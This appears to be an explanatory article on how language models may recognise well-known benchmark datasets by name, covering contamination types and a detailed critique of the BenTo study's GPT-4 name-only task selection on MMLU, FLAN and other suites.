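# Benchmark Names as a Shortcut: How Language Models Recognise Well-Known Datasets, and What This Does to Studies of Reduced Benchmarks

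## Benchmarks, their names, and what contamination means

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, which learn from very large collections of text, including web pages, and can then answer questions, translate or classify. Many benchmarks bundle several tasks, each with its own items and short name. The best-known names appear in papers, code repositories and tutorials across the web, so a model may have learned a good deal about a dataset before anyone tests it on that dataset, and the name alone may be enough to trigger what it learned. This matters for research on reduced benchmarks, where researchers replace a large suite of tests with a few of its tasks and sometimes use a language model to pick those tasks from a list of names.

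### What the name SST-2 stands for

In the name SST-2, SST stands for Stanford Sentiment Treebank and the 2 refers to the dataset's two labels. The task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. One sentence in the set, "naipaul fans may be disappointed", is labelled negative.

The treebank's sentences come from 10,662 excerpts of reviews on the site Rotten Tomatoes, which Pang and Lee published in 2005. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) ran a parser over the excerpts, which split some of them and left 11,855 sentences. They then broke each sentence into its grammatical phrases, 215,154 in all. Three annotators rated each phrase by moving a slider with 25 positions between very negative and very positive. Most annotators stopped at one of five points, so the treebank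 has five levels of sentiment.

The two-label version merges both negative levels into one label and both positive levels into the other, and drops the neutral sentences (*Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets*, 2017). That leaves 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a suite of nine English tasks, lists SST-2 with about 67,000 training examples. The treebank has fewer sentences than that, so the count must include phrases, although the paper describes the labels as sentence-level. The datasets' creators kept the test labels private for four of the nine GLUE tasks, but not for SST-2.

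The name is only five characters long, but someone who recognises it can say a lot about the dataset before seeing an item. The texts are short, English and opinionated. Each answer is one of two words, so guessing gets about half of them right, and there are no neutral sentences. They could also say that the task is much like sentiment classification on IMDB or Yelp reviews, so a suite that holds all three probably measures one skill several times. That overlap is the most useful thing to know when choosing representative tasks.

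### Famous, descriptive and uninformative names

The name "SST-2" is famous but doesn't describe its task, while "Professional Law", a task in MMLU, has a less famous but descriptive name. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It tests 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US foreign policy, with 15,908 four-option questions. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination.

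A lawyer who had never heard of MMLU could correctly guess that its Professional Law task covers torts, contracts and criminal law. The four-option format would be harder to guess. MMLU also has a task called "Miscellaneous", which includes agriculture, pop culture and Fermi estimation (rough numerical estimates). Nobody could work out those topics from the name, which isn't famous outside MMLU either.

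Names do not always fit one kind, since a model may use recall as well as inference when it sees a descriptive name. For example, a model that has read about MMLU may recognise "Professional Medicine" as an MMLU task and recall that its questions come from licensing-exam practice, which the name does not state.

Most datasets in FLAN have names like SST-2's. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) assembled the collection as training material in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They grouped 62 public datasets into twelve clusters and rewrote them as instructions to teach a model to follow instructions. In *BENTO*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) turned a 66-task version into a test suite by sampling 100 questions from each task. A model trained on FLAN has therefore already trained on the tasks in this test.

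### Zero-shot, few-shot and the training cutoff

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the usual definitions of few-shot and zero-shot tests. In a few-shot test, the prompt contains some worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments. In a zero-shot test, it contains only an instruction in plain language. For SST-2, a zero-shot prompt asks whether a given sentence is positive or negative, and a few-shot prompt adds several labelled sentences before that sentence. Neither test changes the model's weights.

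These definitions concern only the prompt. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognises it from training. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, use a stricter sense, in which a zero-shot model has never seen an example of the task. Wei and colleagues take an intermediate position, counting a dataset as unseen if instruction training left out every dataset in its cluster. Their rule does not cover pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from web text. A model whose pre-training data included the SST-2 training set, and whose prompt contains no examples, is therefore zero-shot by Brown and colleagues' definition but not by Li and Flanigan's. Because the prompt-based sense is the common one, exposure during training needs separate terms.

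A model cannot have trained on a dataset that appeared after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The cutoff cannot rule out exposure to SST-2, because the treebank dates from 2013 and is older than any of the large models in question.

Even for newer datasets, the training cutoff is less reliable than it looks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that developers do not intend the cutoffs they publish to separate training data from test data, and that some developers publish none.

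*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) accepts only the release date as a strict limit on what a model knows, and even then a developer can let in newer facts by updating hidden instructions after release. *Dated Data* (2024) estimates an "effective" cutoff from how well a model predicts articles from successive months. The effective cutoff can differ widely from the stated one. *LLMLagBench* (2025) puts the end of reliable knowledge in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, about ten months before the declared cutoff it cites.

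### Kinds of contamination

Data contamination means that a model's training data included benchmark material or text about it. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) classifies contamination by which part of the dataset was in the training data.

Guideline contamination is exposure to a dataset's description or labelling rules. A model trained on an explanation of how the treebank's five levels were merged learns that SST-2 has no neutral sentences, even if it has never seen any of the reviews. Guidelines are often easier to obtain than data. Sainz and colleagues mention ACE05, which requires a licence even though its guidelines are freely available online. SST-2 is a mild case, because its annotators had little more than a slider to guide them and its two labels are nearly self-explanatory. A model gains more from exposure to labelling rules when they are long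 and peculiar.

Raw-text contamination is exposure to the text of the items without the labels. For SST-2, that would be exposure to the Rotten Tomatoes reviews through a web crawl. Pang and Lee derived their original labels from the longer reviews, so a page that contains a sentence may also contain the critic's verdict on the film, which hints at the sentence's label. The hint is imperfect because the treebank's labels record how readers judged a phrase by itself, and a lukewarm sentence can come from a glowing review.

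Annotation contamination is exposure to items together with their labels. *Ask Me Anything* (2022), a paper on prompting, prints the Naipaul sentence and several others from SST-2 with their labels, so any crawler that collects the paper also collects those labelled examples. FLAN, which includes SST-2 in its sentiment cluster, supplies many more such pairs. The damage depends on which portion of the dataset is exposed. According to Sainz and colleagues, exposure to the test portion completely invalidates the experiment. They say that a model exposed to the training or development portion can still be compared with others developed on the same data, but its results can't be called zero-shot or few-shot.

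A name cue is a dataset's name in a prompt, used as a source of information about the task. It works even without leaked answers if the model's training data included the name next to a description. Guideline contamination is therefore enough for a model to identify SST-2 and IMDB as similar datasets.

Li and Flanigan add task contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes labelled examples of a task on which a researcher later calls the model zero-shot or few-shot. The examples need not come from the test dataset. Labelled Yelp reviews would contaminate the task behind SST-2 even if the training data contained no SST-2 sentences. Read broadly, this definition would mean that hardly any web-trained model is zero-shot at sentiment, because the web is full of product reviews with star ratings, which amount to labelled sentiment examples.

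Prior access to a benchmark undermines the claim that a model can do a task it has never met, but not the claim that it classifies film reviews well. More generally, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) say in *Benchmark Contamination* that prior access becomes contamination when it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the claimed capability.

Their own classification goes by the safeguard that each type of contamination defeats. It has five types:

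- direct, where the item itself leaked;
- derivative, where the source material leaked;
- temporal, where the model already knows an outcome it is supposed to predict;
- distributional, where the items are new but their pattern is familiar;
- acquired, where the system finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web.

The reviews behind SST-2 would fall under derivative contamination. Angulo and colleagues list task contamination as a forerunner of the temporal type, which fits SST-2 badly because the sentiment of a film review has no later outcome to leak. Labelled Yelp reviews look closer to the distributional type. Angulo and colleagues give guideline contamination no category of its own, so the 2023 division is more useful for questions about names. Their acquired type is still a useful addition, because a model with web search could look up a dataset name it had not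 seen in training, whatever its training cutoff.

### Why researchers reduce benchmarks

Testing a language model is expensive because the model produces each answer piece by piece and a benchmark can have thousands of questions. MMLU's test set alone has 14,079, and developers who test many versions of a model pay for every run. Zhao and colleagues note that current suites contain tens or hundreds of tasks, and they look for overlap among these tasks that would let a tester drop most of them.

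Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and its full score is the plain average of the task scores, (s₁ + … + s_N)/N. One way to reduce it is to keep k whole tasks and report their average. Another is to keep all N tasks and estimate each score from fewer items. With the first method, if the kept tasks are all law and history, a model that is weak at mathematics looks better than it is, however many questions each task contains. Zhao and colleagues also state that using the smaller average as a direct prediction of the full one assumes the tasks are of similar difficulty. The second method adds random error. For a model that gets half the questions right, a random sample of 100 gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or five percentage points, on that task. Averaging over many tasks reduces this error. A tester can also combine the two methods by choosing a subset of tasks and then using fewer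 items from each.

Names can guide the choice only when whole tasks are being selected, because single items rarely have names. There are 29,260 ways to pick three of MMLU's 57 tasks, so the selector, the model or method that makes the choice, needs a basis for preferring one set to another. Some methods require the scores of many models on the full benchmark. The method of Zhao and colleagues needs runs from a single model. Name-only selection, in which a language model picks representative tasks from their names, needs only a list of tasks and a prompt, so it is an easy baseline for more elaborate methods.

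### Two things "zero-shot baseline" can mean

The selector is separate from the evaluated model, which the benchmark scores. Either can work without examples, so "zero-shot baseline" could describe either one.

When Zhao and colleagues have GPT-4 rank tasks by name, GPT-4 is a zero-shot selector because it sees no items from the tasks. It does not perform the tasks itself, so this baseline is measured by the difference between other models' scores on the chosen tasks and their scores on the full benchmark. The same paper also uses "zero-shot performance" in the ordinary sense, to mean an evaluated model's score on a task with no examples in the prompt. That score is the reference point for transferability, which is how much examples of one task help a model on another.

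A confound is an alternative cause that could have produced the result a study credits to something else, and the two baselines are open to different confounds. Suppose a name-only selector chooses well, and a researcher concludes that language models can judge from names which tasks are representative. The model may instead be recalling what the datasets contain, or even published tables of other models' scores on them. Testing the selector on a new benchmark with unfamiliar names would help distinguish these explanations, because the model could not rely on recall. If the claim is only that GPT-4 picks good tasks from FLAN, its knowledge of the datasets is not a confound, because that is how it picks them. Nor can that knowledge explain why a new method beats the name-only selector, since it makes the selector harder to beat.

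An evaluated model's zero-shot score, usually taken to reflect general ability, may instead reflect training on labelled examples. Such training can also distort measurements of transferability between tasks. A model that already scores 90% without examples can gain at most ten points from them, so a small gain might look like evidence that two tasks are unrelated. Reduced benchmarks should be checked for uneven exposure across tasks. If the evaluated models had trained on the chosen tasks but none of the others, they would probably score higher on the reduced benchmark than on the full one, regardless of what the selector knew.

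A selector's familiarity with SST-2 is a separate problem from contamination in the evaluated models, so hiding task names from the selector and finding evaluated models with clean training data cannot substitute for each other. On MMLU, both the selector and the evaluated models may see a task name, because the standard prompt from Hendrycks and colleagues begins by stating the subject of the questions.

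## The BenTo study: GPT-4 chooses benchmark tasks from their names

The most direct test of name-only selection is a baseline in BenTo, a method for choosing benchmark tasks that Zhao and colleagues posted in October 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They had GPT-4 rank tasks using only their names, then compared its choices with BenTo's and with random ones. GPT-4 did well for some benchmarks and subset sizes and very badly for others. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of its success to famous names such as SST-2.

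### How BenTo chooses tasks

BenTo measures how examples from one task affect a model's answers on another. For a pair of tasks i and j, Zhao and colleagues give a language model task i's instruction, five random questions from task i with their answers, and one question from task j to answer. On MMLU, five solved astronomy questions might come before a virology question. The prompt's opening line introduces the questions as astronomy questions, so the prompt names the task that supplies the examples but not the task the model has to answer. The FLAN prompt contains no dataset names.

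The model is Llama-2-13B for MMLU and Llama-2-7B for FLAN. Given examples from task i, it answers every test question in task j. The procedure runs ten times with different examples, and the cell Aᵢⱼ of a matrix A holds the average score. MMLU's 57 tasks give 3,249 cells, which require roughly eight million answers. The main experiments took about three days on four A100 GPUs, whereas the name-only baseline needs little more than a prompt.

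In the raw matrix, a column of high scores mostly means that task j is easy. BenTo therefore subtracts each column's average from every cell in it:

Aᵢⱼ ← Aᵢⱼ − (A₁ⱼ + … + A_Nⱼ)/N

If the model scores 40% on virology averaged over all the sources of examples, and 43% after astronomy examples, the astronomy–virology cell is +3 points. Subtracting the model's zero-shot virology score first would not change this centred result, because the same number would be subtracted from every cell in the column. However, a model that had already trained on virology questions might show smaller differences within the column.

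After centring, row i is a profile of what task i's examples do for every task in the benchmark. BenTo takes the Euclidean distance Eᵢⱼ between rows i and j, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to N dimensions, and turns it into a similarity:

Sᵢⱼ = c − Eᵢⱼ

The constant c is large enough to keep every similarity positive. Two tasks are similar in this sense when their examples have similar effects on the rest of the benchmark, whether or not one task's examples help with the other.

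Zhao and colleagues call the version that uses these similarities directly BenTo-sim. Another version, BenTo-le, first applies Laplacian eigenmaps, a technique that places the tasks in a space where close neighbours stay close and long distances matter less. It then measures similarity by the angle between the tasks' positions.

To choose k tasks, BenTo borrows the facility-location problem from operations research, where a planner places warehouses so that each customer has one nearby. Here the tasks are both the customers and the possible sites. The method looks for the set X of k tasks that maximises

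f(X) = Σᵢ max_{j in X} Sᵢⱼ

which adds up, over all tasks in the benchmark, the similarity between each task and its closest chosen task.

In a benchmark with two sentiment tasks and two translation tasks, a task's similarity might be 10 with itself, 9 with the other task of its kind and 2 with the rest. Choosing one sentiment task gives 10 + 9 + 2 + 2 = 23. Adding the other sentiment task raises the total only to 24, while adding a translation task raises it to 38. BenTo adds tasks greedily, taking whichever one raises the total most at each step, so it would pick the translation task. This also means that its set of seven tasks is always its set of six plus one more. The greedy search is fast, and it comes close to the best possible set because the objective has diminishing returns, meaning that a task adds less when the set already contains a similar one.

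This objective does not ensure that the chosen tasks are as difficult, on average, as the full benchmark, and centring has removed the column averages that would show difficulty. BenTo can therefore cover every kind of task and still get the overall score wrong.

### The error measure and the baselines

Zhao and colleagues use each model's average score on the chosen tasks as a prediction of its score on the full benchmark. They square the prediction errors, average them over the models and take the square root. They then divide by the root mean square of the full-benchmark scores to get the normalised root mean square error (NRMSE). On MMLU, where the models typically score around 55%, an NRMSE of 0.03 means the predictions are typically off by about 1.6 percentage points. The printed formula omits a square in the denominator, but the individual models' scores give the reported errors only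 when the square is included.

The random baseline is the average NRMSE of 1,000 randomly chosen sets of k tasks. Another baseline uses BM25, a classic search-engine formula that scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. Zhao and colleagues replace the transfer matrix with BM25 scores between the tasks' texts, including instructions and solutions. The rest of the method is unchanged, so BM25 also has a "sim" and an "le" variant.

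In the baseline, GPT-4 suggests representative tasks and ranks them using only their names. Zhao and colleagues note that it probably has prior knowledge of these benchmarks, which may have been in its training data. They publish the prompts for the transfer experiments but not the GPT-4 prompt, and they report one GPT-4 result for each benchmark and subset size. It is therefore unclear how much the ranking would change with a differently worded prompt or on a second run.

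### Results on MMLU

The table shows the NRMSE (lower is better) for each number of tasks k that Zhao and colleagues tried. The MMLU errors cover nine evaluated models, and the FLAN errors cover six.

| k | MMLU: GPT-4 | MMLU: random | MMLU: BenTo-le | MMLU: BenTo-sim | FLAN: GPT-4 | FLAN: random | FLAN: BenTo-le | FLAN: BenTo-sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.213 | 0.228 | 0.051 | 0.123 | 7.48 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
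| 2 | 0.078 | 0.163 | 0.098 | 0.061 | 3.29 | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.029 | 0.177 | 1.86 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.077 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.119 | 1.36 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.045 | 0.101 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 1.44 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.160 | 0.104 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.168 | 0.039 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
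| 9 | 0.168 | 0.095 | 0.147 | 0.029 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.113 | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 11 | – | – | – | – | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 12 | – | – | – | – | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

On MMLU, GPT-4's selections have a lower error than the random average for every k from 1 to 6. With six tasks the error is 0.034, less than a third of the random figure and nearly as low as BenTo-le's 0.031. With seven tasks the error rises to 0.160, against 0.104 for random choice, and it stays above the random average up to k = 10.

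The random figure is the average error of 1,000 sets of six tasks, while GPT-4's is the error of a single set. Some random sets must do better than their average, and the table does not show how many had an error of 0.034 or less. The rank of GPT-4's set among the random ones would be a better measure of whether GPT-4 chose well or was lucky.

Zhao and colleagues report that their methods consistently outperform the GPT-4 baseline on MMLU. This holds if the better BenTo variant is counted at each k, but a tester has to pick a variant beforehand, and GPT-4 beats BenTo-le at k = 2 and BenTo-sim at every k from 3 to 6. The variants start from the same transfer matrix, but their errors can differ sharply. With three tasks, BenTo-le has an error of 0.029 and BenTo-sim 0.177. The headline figure of a 3% error with 5% of the tasks comes from BenTo-le.

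The published version of the paper also breaks down the errors at k = 3 by model. It labels the name-only column "ChatGPT", but the errors for the original nine models combine to 0.093, the same as GPT-4's figure in the main MMLU table. The published version evaluates five more models, and the error with all 14 would be 0.079, so the main table still covers only the original nine.

GPT-4's three tasks overestimate the full score for 12 of the 14 models, by as much as 9 points for Gemma-7B and by 3.9 points on average across all 14. This average overestimate accounts for more than 60% of the mean squared error, so most of the error comes from GPT-4 choosing tasks that were too easy. Choosing by name is prone to this error because MMLU's task names give a subject and sometimes a school level, but not how difficult models find the questions. The error would matter less to a tester who only wanted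 to rank models, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged.

### The "professional law" episode

At k = 7, GPT-4 added "professional law", justifying the choice by calling the task "relevant for understanding societal structures". Zhao and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable, but point out that professional law clusters with anatomy, nutrition and college medicine in their transfer data. They take this as evidence that their method captures relationships between tasks that are not apparent from their names.

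Some of their other clusters are also odd. Virology and medical genetics fall under international security, and electrical engineering falls under finance. These groupings could reflect something real, such as the length or form of the questions, or they could be noise. Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement with Phi-2, a much smaller model, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of transfer scores, which suggests a real pattern. However, they do not say whether they centred the columns first. Without centring, the correlation could be high simply because both models do worse on the same tasks.

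The cluster does not explain why the error jumped. If the chosen tasks count equally, a seventh task has a weight of only one seventh. To raise the NRMSE from 0.034 to 0.160, the models' scores on professional law would have to differ from their averages on the other six tasks by about 48 points. Guessing, which gets a quarter of four-option questions right, would put the scores only about 31 points below those averages.

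The jump makes more sense if the calculation pooled all the questions from the chosen tasks. Professional law is by far the largest task in MMLU, with about 1,500 of the roughly 14,000 test questions, so it would outweigh six tasks of average size. To produce the jump, the models would then need to score only about 14 points lower on law than on the other tasks, which is plausible. Zhao and colleagues do not describe how they combined the tasks, so pooling is an inference from their numbers. If it is right, GPT-4's mistake came more from adding one very large and difficult task than from misjudging what law resembles.

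BenTo-le's error jumps in almost the same way one step later, from 0.060 at k = 7 to 0.168 at k = 8. This jump is also too big for a task with a weight of one eighth, and the error stays above random at k = 9 and 10. BenTo-le failed this way despite using the transfer matrix, so such failures are weak evidence that judging tasks by their names is the problem.

### Results on FLAN

On FLAN, by contrast, GPT-4's first choice has an error of 7.48, about six times the random average of 1.27. GPT-4 remains worse than random up to k = 5, beats it from k = 6 onwards, and beats both BenTo variants at k = 9, 10 and 11. Its lowest error is 0.09, with 11 of the 66 tasks. Adding a twelfth task raises the error to 0.44. BenTo-sim reaches 0.04 with only three tasks, but its error rises to 0.30 by k = 6.

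Errors this large are possible because Zhao and colleagues score FLAN by perplexity rather than accuracy. They do this because FLAN includes translation and summarisation, where there is no single correct answer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the reference answer. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave the answer full probability, and there is no upper limit, so a single task with extremely high perplexity can dominate an average. When Zhao and colleagues built the transfer matrix for FLAN, they found the perplexity values too distorted to use directly, so they also divided them by their standard deviation.

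The errors suggest roughly how GPT-4's choices went wrong. An underestimate can be off by at most 100%, so an NRMSE of 7.48 must come from overestimates. GPT-4's first task must have had a perplexity about 8.5 times the benchmark's average. If its next choices had very low perplexity by comparison, the average over k tasks would be about 8.5/k times the benchmark's average. That would give errors of about 3.2 with two tasks and 1.8 with three, close to the actual errors of 3.29 and 1.86.

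Later in the ranking, a couple of tasks with higher perplexity slow the decline, but by k = 11 the average is within about 9% of the full score. On this reading, much of GPT-4's improvement came from adding tasks that reduced the effect of a very poor first choice. Zhao and colleagues do not list the tasks that GPT-4 chose, so readers cannot check the reconstruction against them. However, the BM25-sim baseline, which compares only the tasks' texts and uses no prior information about SST-2, follows a similar path, from 7.93 with one task to 0.65 with seven and 0.24 with twelve.

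### AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard

Zhao and colleagues report two smaller tests in an appendix. One evaluates four models on the English part of AGIEval, which has nine multiple-choice tasks, mostly from real exams for people. The error of GPT-4's selections falls from 0.48 with one task to 0.07 with six. BenTo-le has a lower error at every size and reaches 0.03. Six tasks are two thirds of the benchmark, so little is left to predict, and Zhao and colleagues consider AGIEval too small to be an ideal test.

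BIG-Bench Hard has 27 reasoning tasks, and the results cover eight models. The error from GPT-4's choice of tasks starts at 0.540, falls to 0.086 at k = 3, rises to 0.212 at k = 6 and ends at 0.072 with eight tasks (k = 8). It is lower than the error of both BenTo variants at k = 3, 4 and 8. BM25-sim has the lowest error overall, 0.032 at k = 7.

Neither appendix table allows a proper comparison with random choice. On BIG-Bench Hard, the random error rises from 0.389 with one task to 1.063 with two, 2.029 with three and 7.020 with eight. On AGIEval it rises in the same way, to 5.12 with six tasks. The error should fall as more tasks are chosen, as it does on MMLU and FLAN. The values for k tasks are close to k − 1, as they would be if the task scores had been added up instead of averaged. The published version from Zhao and colleagues repeats the preprint's numbers, so the mistake is in the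 paper itself. Only the values for k = 1 look usable, and they show GPT-4 doing worse than random on both benchmarks, with errors of 0.48 against 0.34 on AGIEval and 0.540 against 0.389 on BIG-Bench Hard.

### The SST-2 explanation

Zhao and colleagues write that GPT-4 does relatively better on FLAN than on MMLU, and they attribute this mainly to the task names. FLAN's tasks are named after established datasets such as SST-2, which GPT-4 has probably encountered in training, so it can infer what each task contains without seeing an example. This explanation holds only if GPT-4 did better on FLAN, the FLAN names gave it more information than the MMLU names, it learned about the datasets in training, and this knowledge helped it choose better tasks.

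GPT-4 does better on FLAN than on MMLU by two measures and worse by a third. It beats both BenTo variants at three of the twelve sizes on FLAN, but never on MMLU. Its lowest error is also a smaller fraction of random selection's lowest error on FLAN (0.09 against 0.49) than on MMLU (0.034 against 0.091), but the best size is known only after running the full benchmark. Averaged over all sizes, GPT-4's error is slightly lower than random selection's on MMLU (0.119 against 0.128) and about twice as high on FLAN (1.45 against 0.74).

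Some of GPT-4's advantage over BenTo-le on FLAN may come from a poor choice of the constant c. Zhao and colleagues checked their choice on MMLU, and it suited FLAN less well. Of the 1,000 other values they tried, 872 improved BenTo-le's best result on FLAN and 340 improved it on MMLU. This would not affect BenTo-sim, whose choices do not depend on c.

The FLAN names are not clearly more informative than the MMLU names. Most MMLU names describe their tasks, while a name like "SST-2" helps only a selector that recognises it and can recall more about the dataset than a subject name already gives. GPT-4 may well have done so, but MMLU is also famous and has been public since 2020. When Zhao and colleagues introduce the GPT-4 baseline, they suggest that GPT-4 probably has prior knowledge of the tasks, and they do not limit this to FLAN. If GPT-4 saw both benchmarks in training, exposure alone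 cannot explain the difference between them.

GPT-4's exposure to SST-2 and the other FLAN datasets is the easiest part to accept, since most of them are older than GPT-4, but Zhao and colleagues do not test it. They could have asked GPT-4 to describe each dataset from its name and checked whether its choices were better on the sets of names it described correctly.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that knowledge of the datasets led to better choices. If recognising datasets helped GPT-4 pick representative tasks, the benefit should appear in its first few choices, when each task has the most influence on the average. But GPT-4 does far worse than random there, and it succeeds only after later choices dilute the effect of its extreme first one. GPT-4 may still have recognised the names. It may have picked its first task as typical using accurate information about its contents,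 but with no information about how high models' perplexity on it would be. Papers about SST-2 report accuracy, which would be little help in predicting the perplexity of answers in FLAN's format.

The two benchmarks also differ in ways other than fame. MMLU is scored by accuracy and FLAN by perplexity. All MMLU tasks are four-option questions, whereas FLAN ranges from classification to translation, so its tasks may be easier to sort into distinct groups. A selector could do well by taking one task from each of FLAN's twelve published clusters, and GPT-4's best result comes at eleven tasks. If those tasks came from eleven different clusters, that would support the idea that GPT-4 recalled how FLAN is organised, but again the list of its choices is missing.

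BIG-Bench Hard does not fit the explanation neatly. GPT-4 beats both BenTo variants there at three of eight sizes, a larger share than on FLAN, with performance scored by accuracy. The task names listed in *Select Smarter, Not More* (2026) include "boolean expressions", "date understanding", "word sorting" and "object counting", which describe their tasks quite well, although others, such as "snarks" and "ruin names", do not. GPT-4 can therefore compete with BenTo on a benchmark where many of the names are plain descriptions. But BIG-Bench Hard is also well known, so recall could have helped too.

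The FLAN figures are also very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing a new group of models from the evaluated ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the error. GPT-4's error on FLAN is 6.867 ± 3.020 at k = 1. Its range overlaps with BenTo-sim's at k = 11, where GPT-4 has 0.087 ± 0.038 and BenTo-sim 0.161 ± 0.071, but not at k = 10, where GPT-4 has 0.123 ± 0.054 and BenTo-sim 0.323 ± 0.142. The uncertainty is much smaller on MMLU, for example 0.041 ± 0.005 for GPT-4 at k = 6.

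The spread on FLAN is about 44% of the average for every method and every size. This would happen if the same one or two models, presumably those with the highest perplexities, dominated the error everywhere. The six models would then provide less evidence than six independent ones. The methods' errors would also rise and fall together across bootstrap samples, so comparing their ranges would not be a good way to tell whether GPT-4 beat BenTo. Zhao and colleagues would have to bootstrap the difference between the two methods' errors, and even that would leave out the variation in GPT-4's own ranking.

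Zhao and colleagues' explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not run a control with disguised task names. GPT-4 could rank the FLAN tasks three times, using their real names, short descriptions without names, and arbitrary codes. It could only guess from the codes. The descriptions would let it reason about the content without recognising the dataset, so any further improvement with the real names would point to recall. The same three runs on MMLU would show whether its descriptive names already contain most of the information GPT-4 uses.

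### Later work on choosing tasks

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated name-only selection with GPT-4 or a newer model, perhaps partly because researchers can use past scores to choose tasks instead. According to *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026), coreset methods, which reduce a benchmark to a small representative subset, rely on correlations between past scores and become fragile when those correlations no longer hold.

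Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and searched greedily for the few benchmarks that best predict the rest. Their set of five includes MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. It predicts a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points, although they chose and tested the set on the same scores. They did not compare their set with five benchmarks picked by a current model from the 133 names, though this would be simple to do. In a separate experiment, they found that GPT-5.5 predicted individual scores less accurately when they hid the model and benchmark names.

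A model can judge a dataset's difficulty to some extent from its content alone, without its name. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 descriptions of datasets and test set-ups with the dataset names removed, and asked it to predict the scores that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had achieved. On results from 2023 and 2024, its average error was 14.7 points, compared with 21.4 for always guessing the average score. GPT-4 may therefore not have needed to recognise SST-2 to choose sensibly. But GPT-5's error was much larger than the 3.9 points by which GPT-4's three MMLU tasks were too easy.

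BenTo's advantage is also smaller than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that a random 5% of the questions from all 57 MMLU tasks gives an NRMSE of 0.029, the same as BenTo-le's three complete tasks, which contain 5.8% of the questions. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) likewise found that random questions do about as well as BenTo's selection. Zhao and colleagues got a slightly lower error, 0.026, by randomly sampling questions from 21 tasks chosen by BenTo-sim, using only 2% of MMLU's questions in total.

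## What a dataset name can call up in a model

The BenTo results don't show how much information GPT-4 had stored about the datasets whose names it ranked. For SST-2, this could range from a rough description of the topic to the label of a particular sentence. The table orders these kinds of information from most general to most specific.

| What the name could retrieve | Example for SST-2 | Use in choosing tasks | Effect on an evaluated model's score |
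|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Opinions about films | Shows which tasks cover similar ground | Small, since the prompt usually makes the topic clear |
| Input format and label set | One English sentence; "positive" or "negative" | Separates different kinds of task | Can prevent answers in the wrong form |
| Labelling rules | No neutral sentences | Minor | Larger when the rules are unusual |
| Published scores and similar tasks | Other models' accuracy; the likeness to IMDB | Shows difficulty and overlap | None |
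| Item texts | The sentence about Naipaul fans | Very little | Small without the labels |
| Item labels | That this sentence is negative | Very little | Raises the score directly |

Name-only selection needs at most the first four kinds of knowledge. The most useful are the overlap between tasks and published scores. Published scores can show whether the chosen tasks are about as hard as the full benchmark, which GPT-4 misjudged on MMLU. Memorised items would add very little, because even fifty memorised SST-2 sentences wouldn't show how well other models classify them.

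When a model is being evaluated, remembering the dataset's items affects its score most. Remembered labels inflate the score because the model can answer without classifying anything, while remembered texts alone help less. Knowing the format or the labelling rules can also raise the score. For example, a model that knows the two permitted answers won't lose marks by replying "favourable". That arguably makes the score a better measure of sentiment classification, but it puts models that don't know the format at a disadvantage.

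A model can have specific knowledge of a dataset without having more general knowledge of it. For example, it may have memorised a sentence from Rotten Tomatoes without connecting it to the name SST-2. The name would then not call up the sentence, and hiding the name would not stop the model from using what it remembers. What a name can call up depends on what appeared alongside it in training.

### How names become tied to tasks

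Papers, code and dataset pages repeatedly put benchmark names next to descriptions of the benchmarks. A table in the survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each benchmark's name, output type, size and a short description. Its entry for MMLU-Pro lists about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, with ten options each. An appendix to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) explains how answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are scored. The worked solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, and the scoring program ignores commas and currency symbols.

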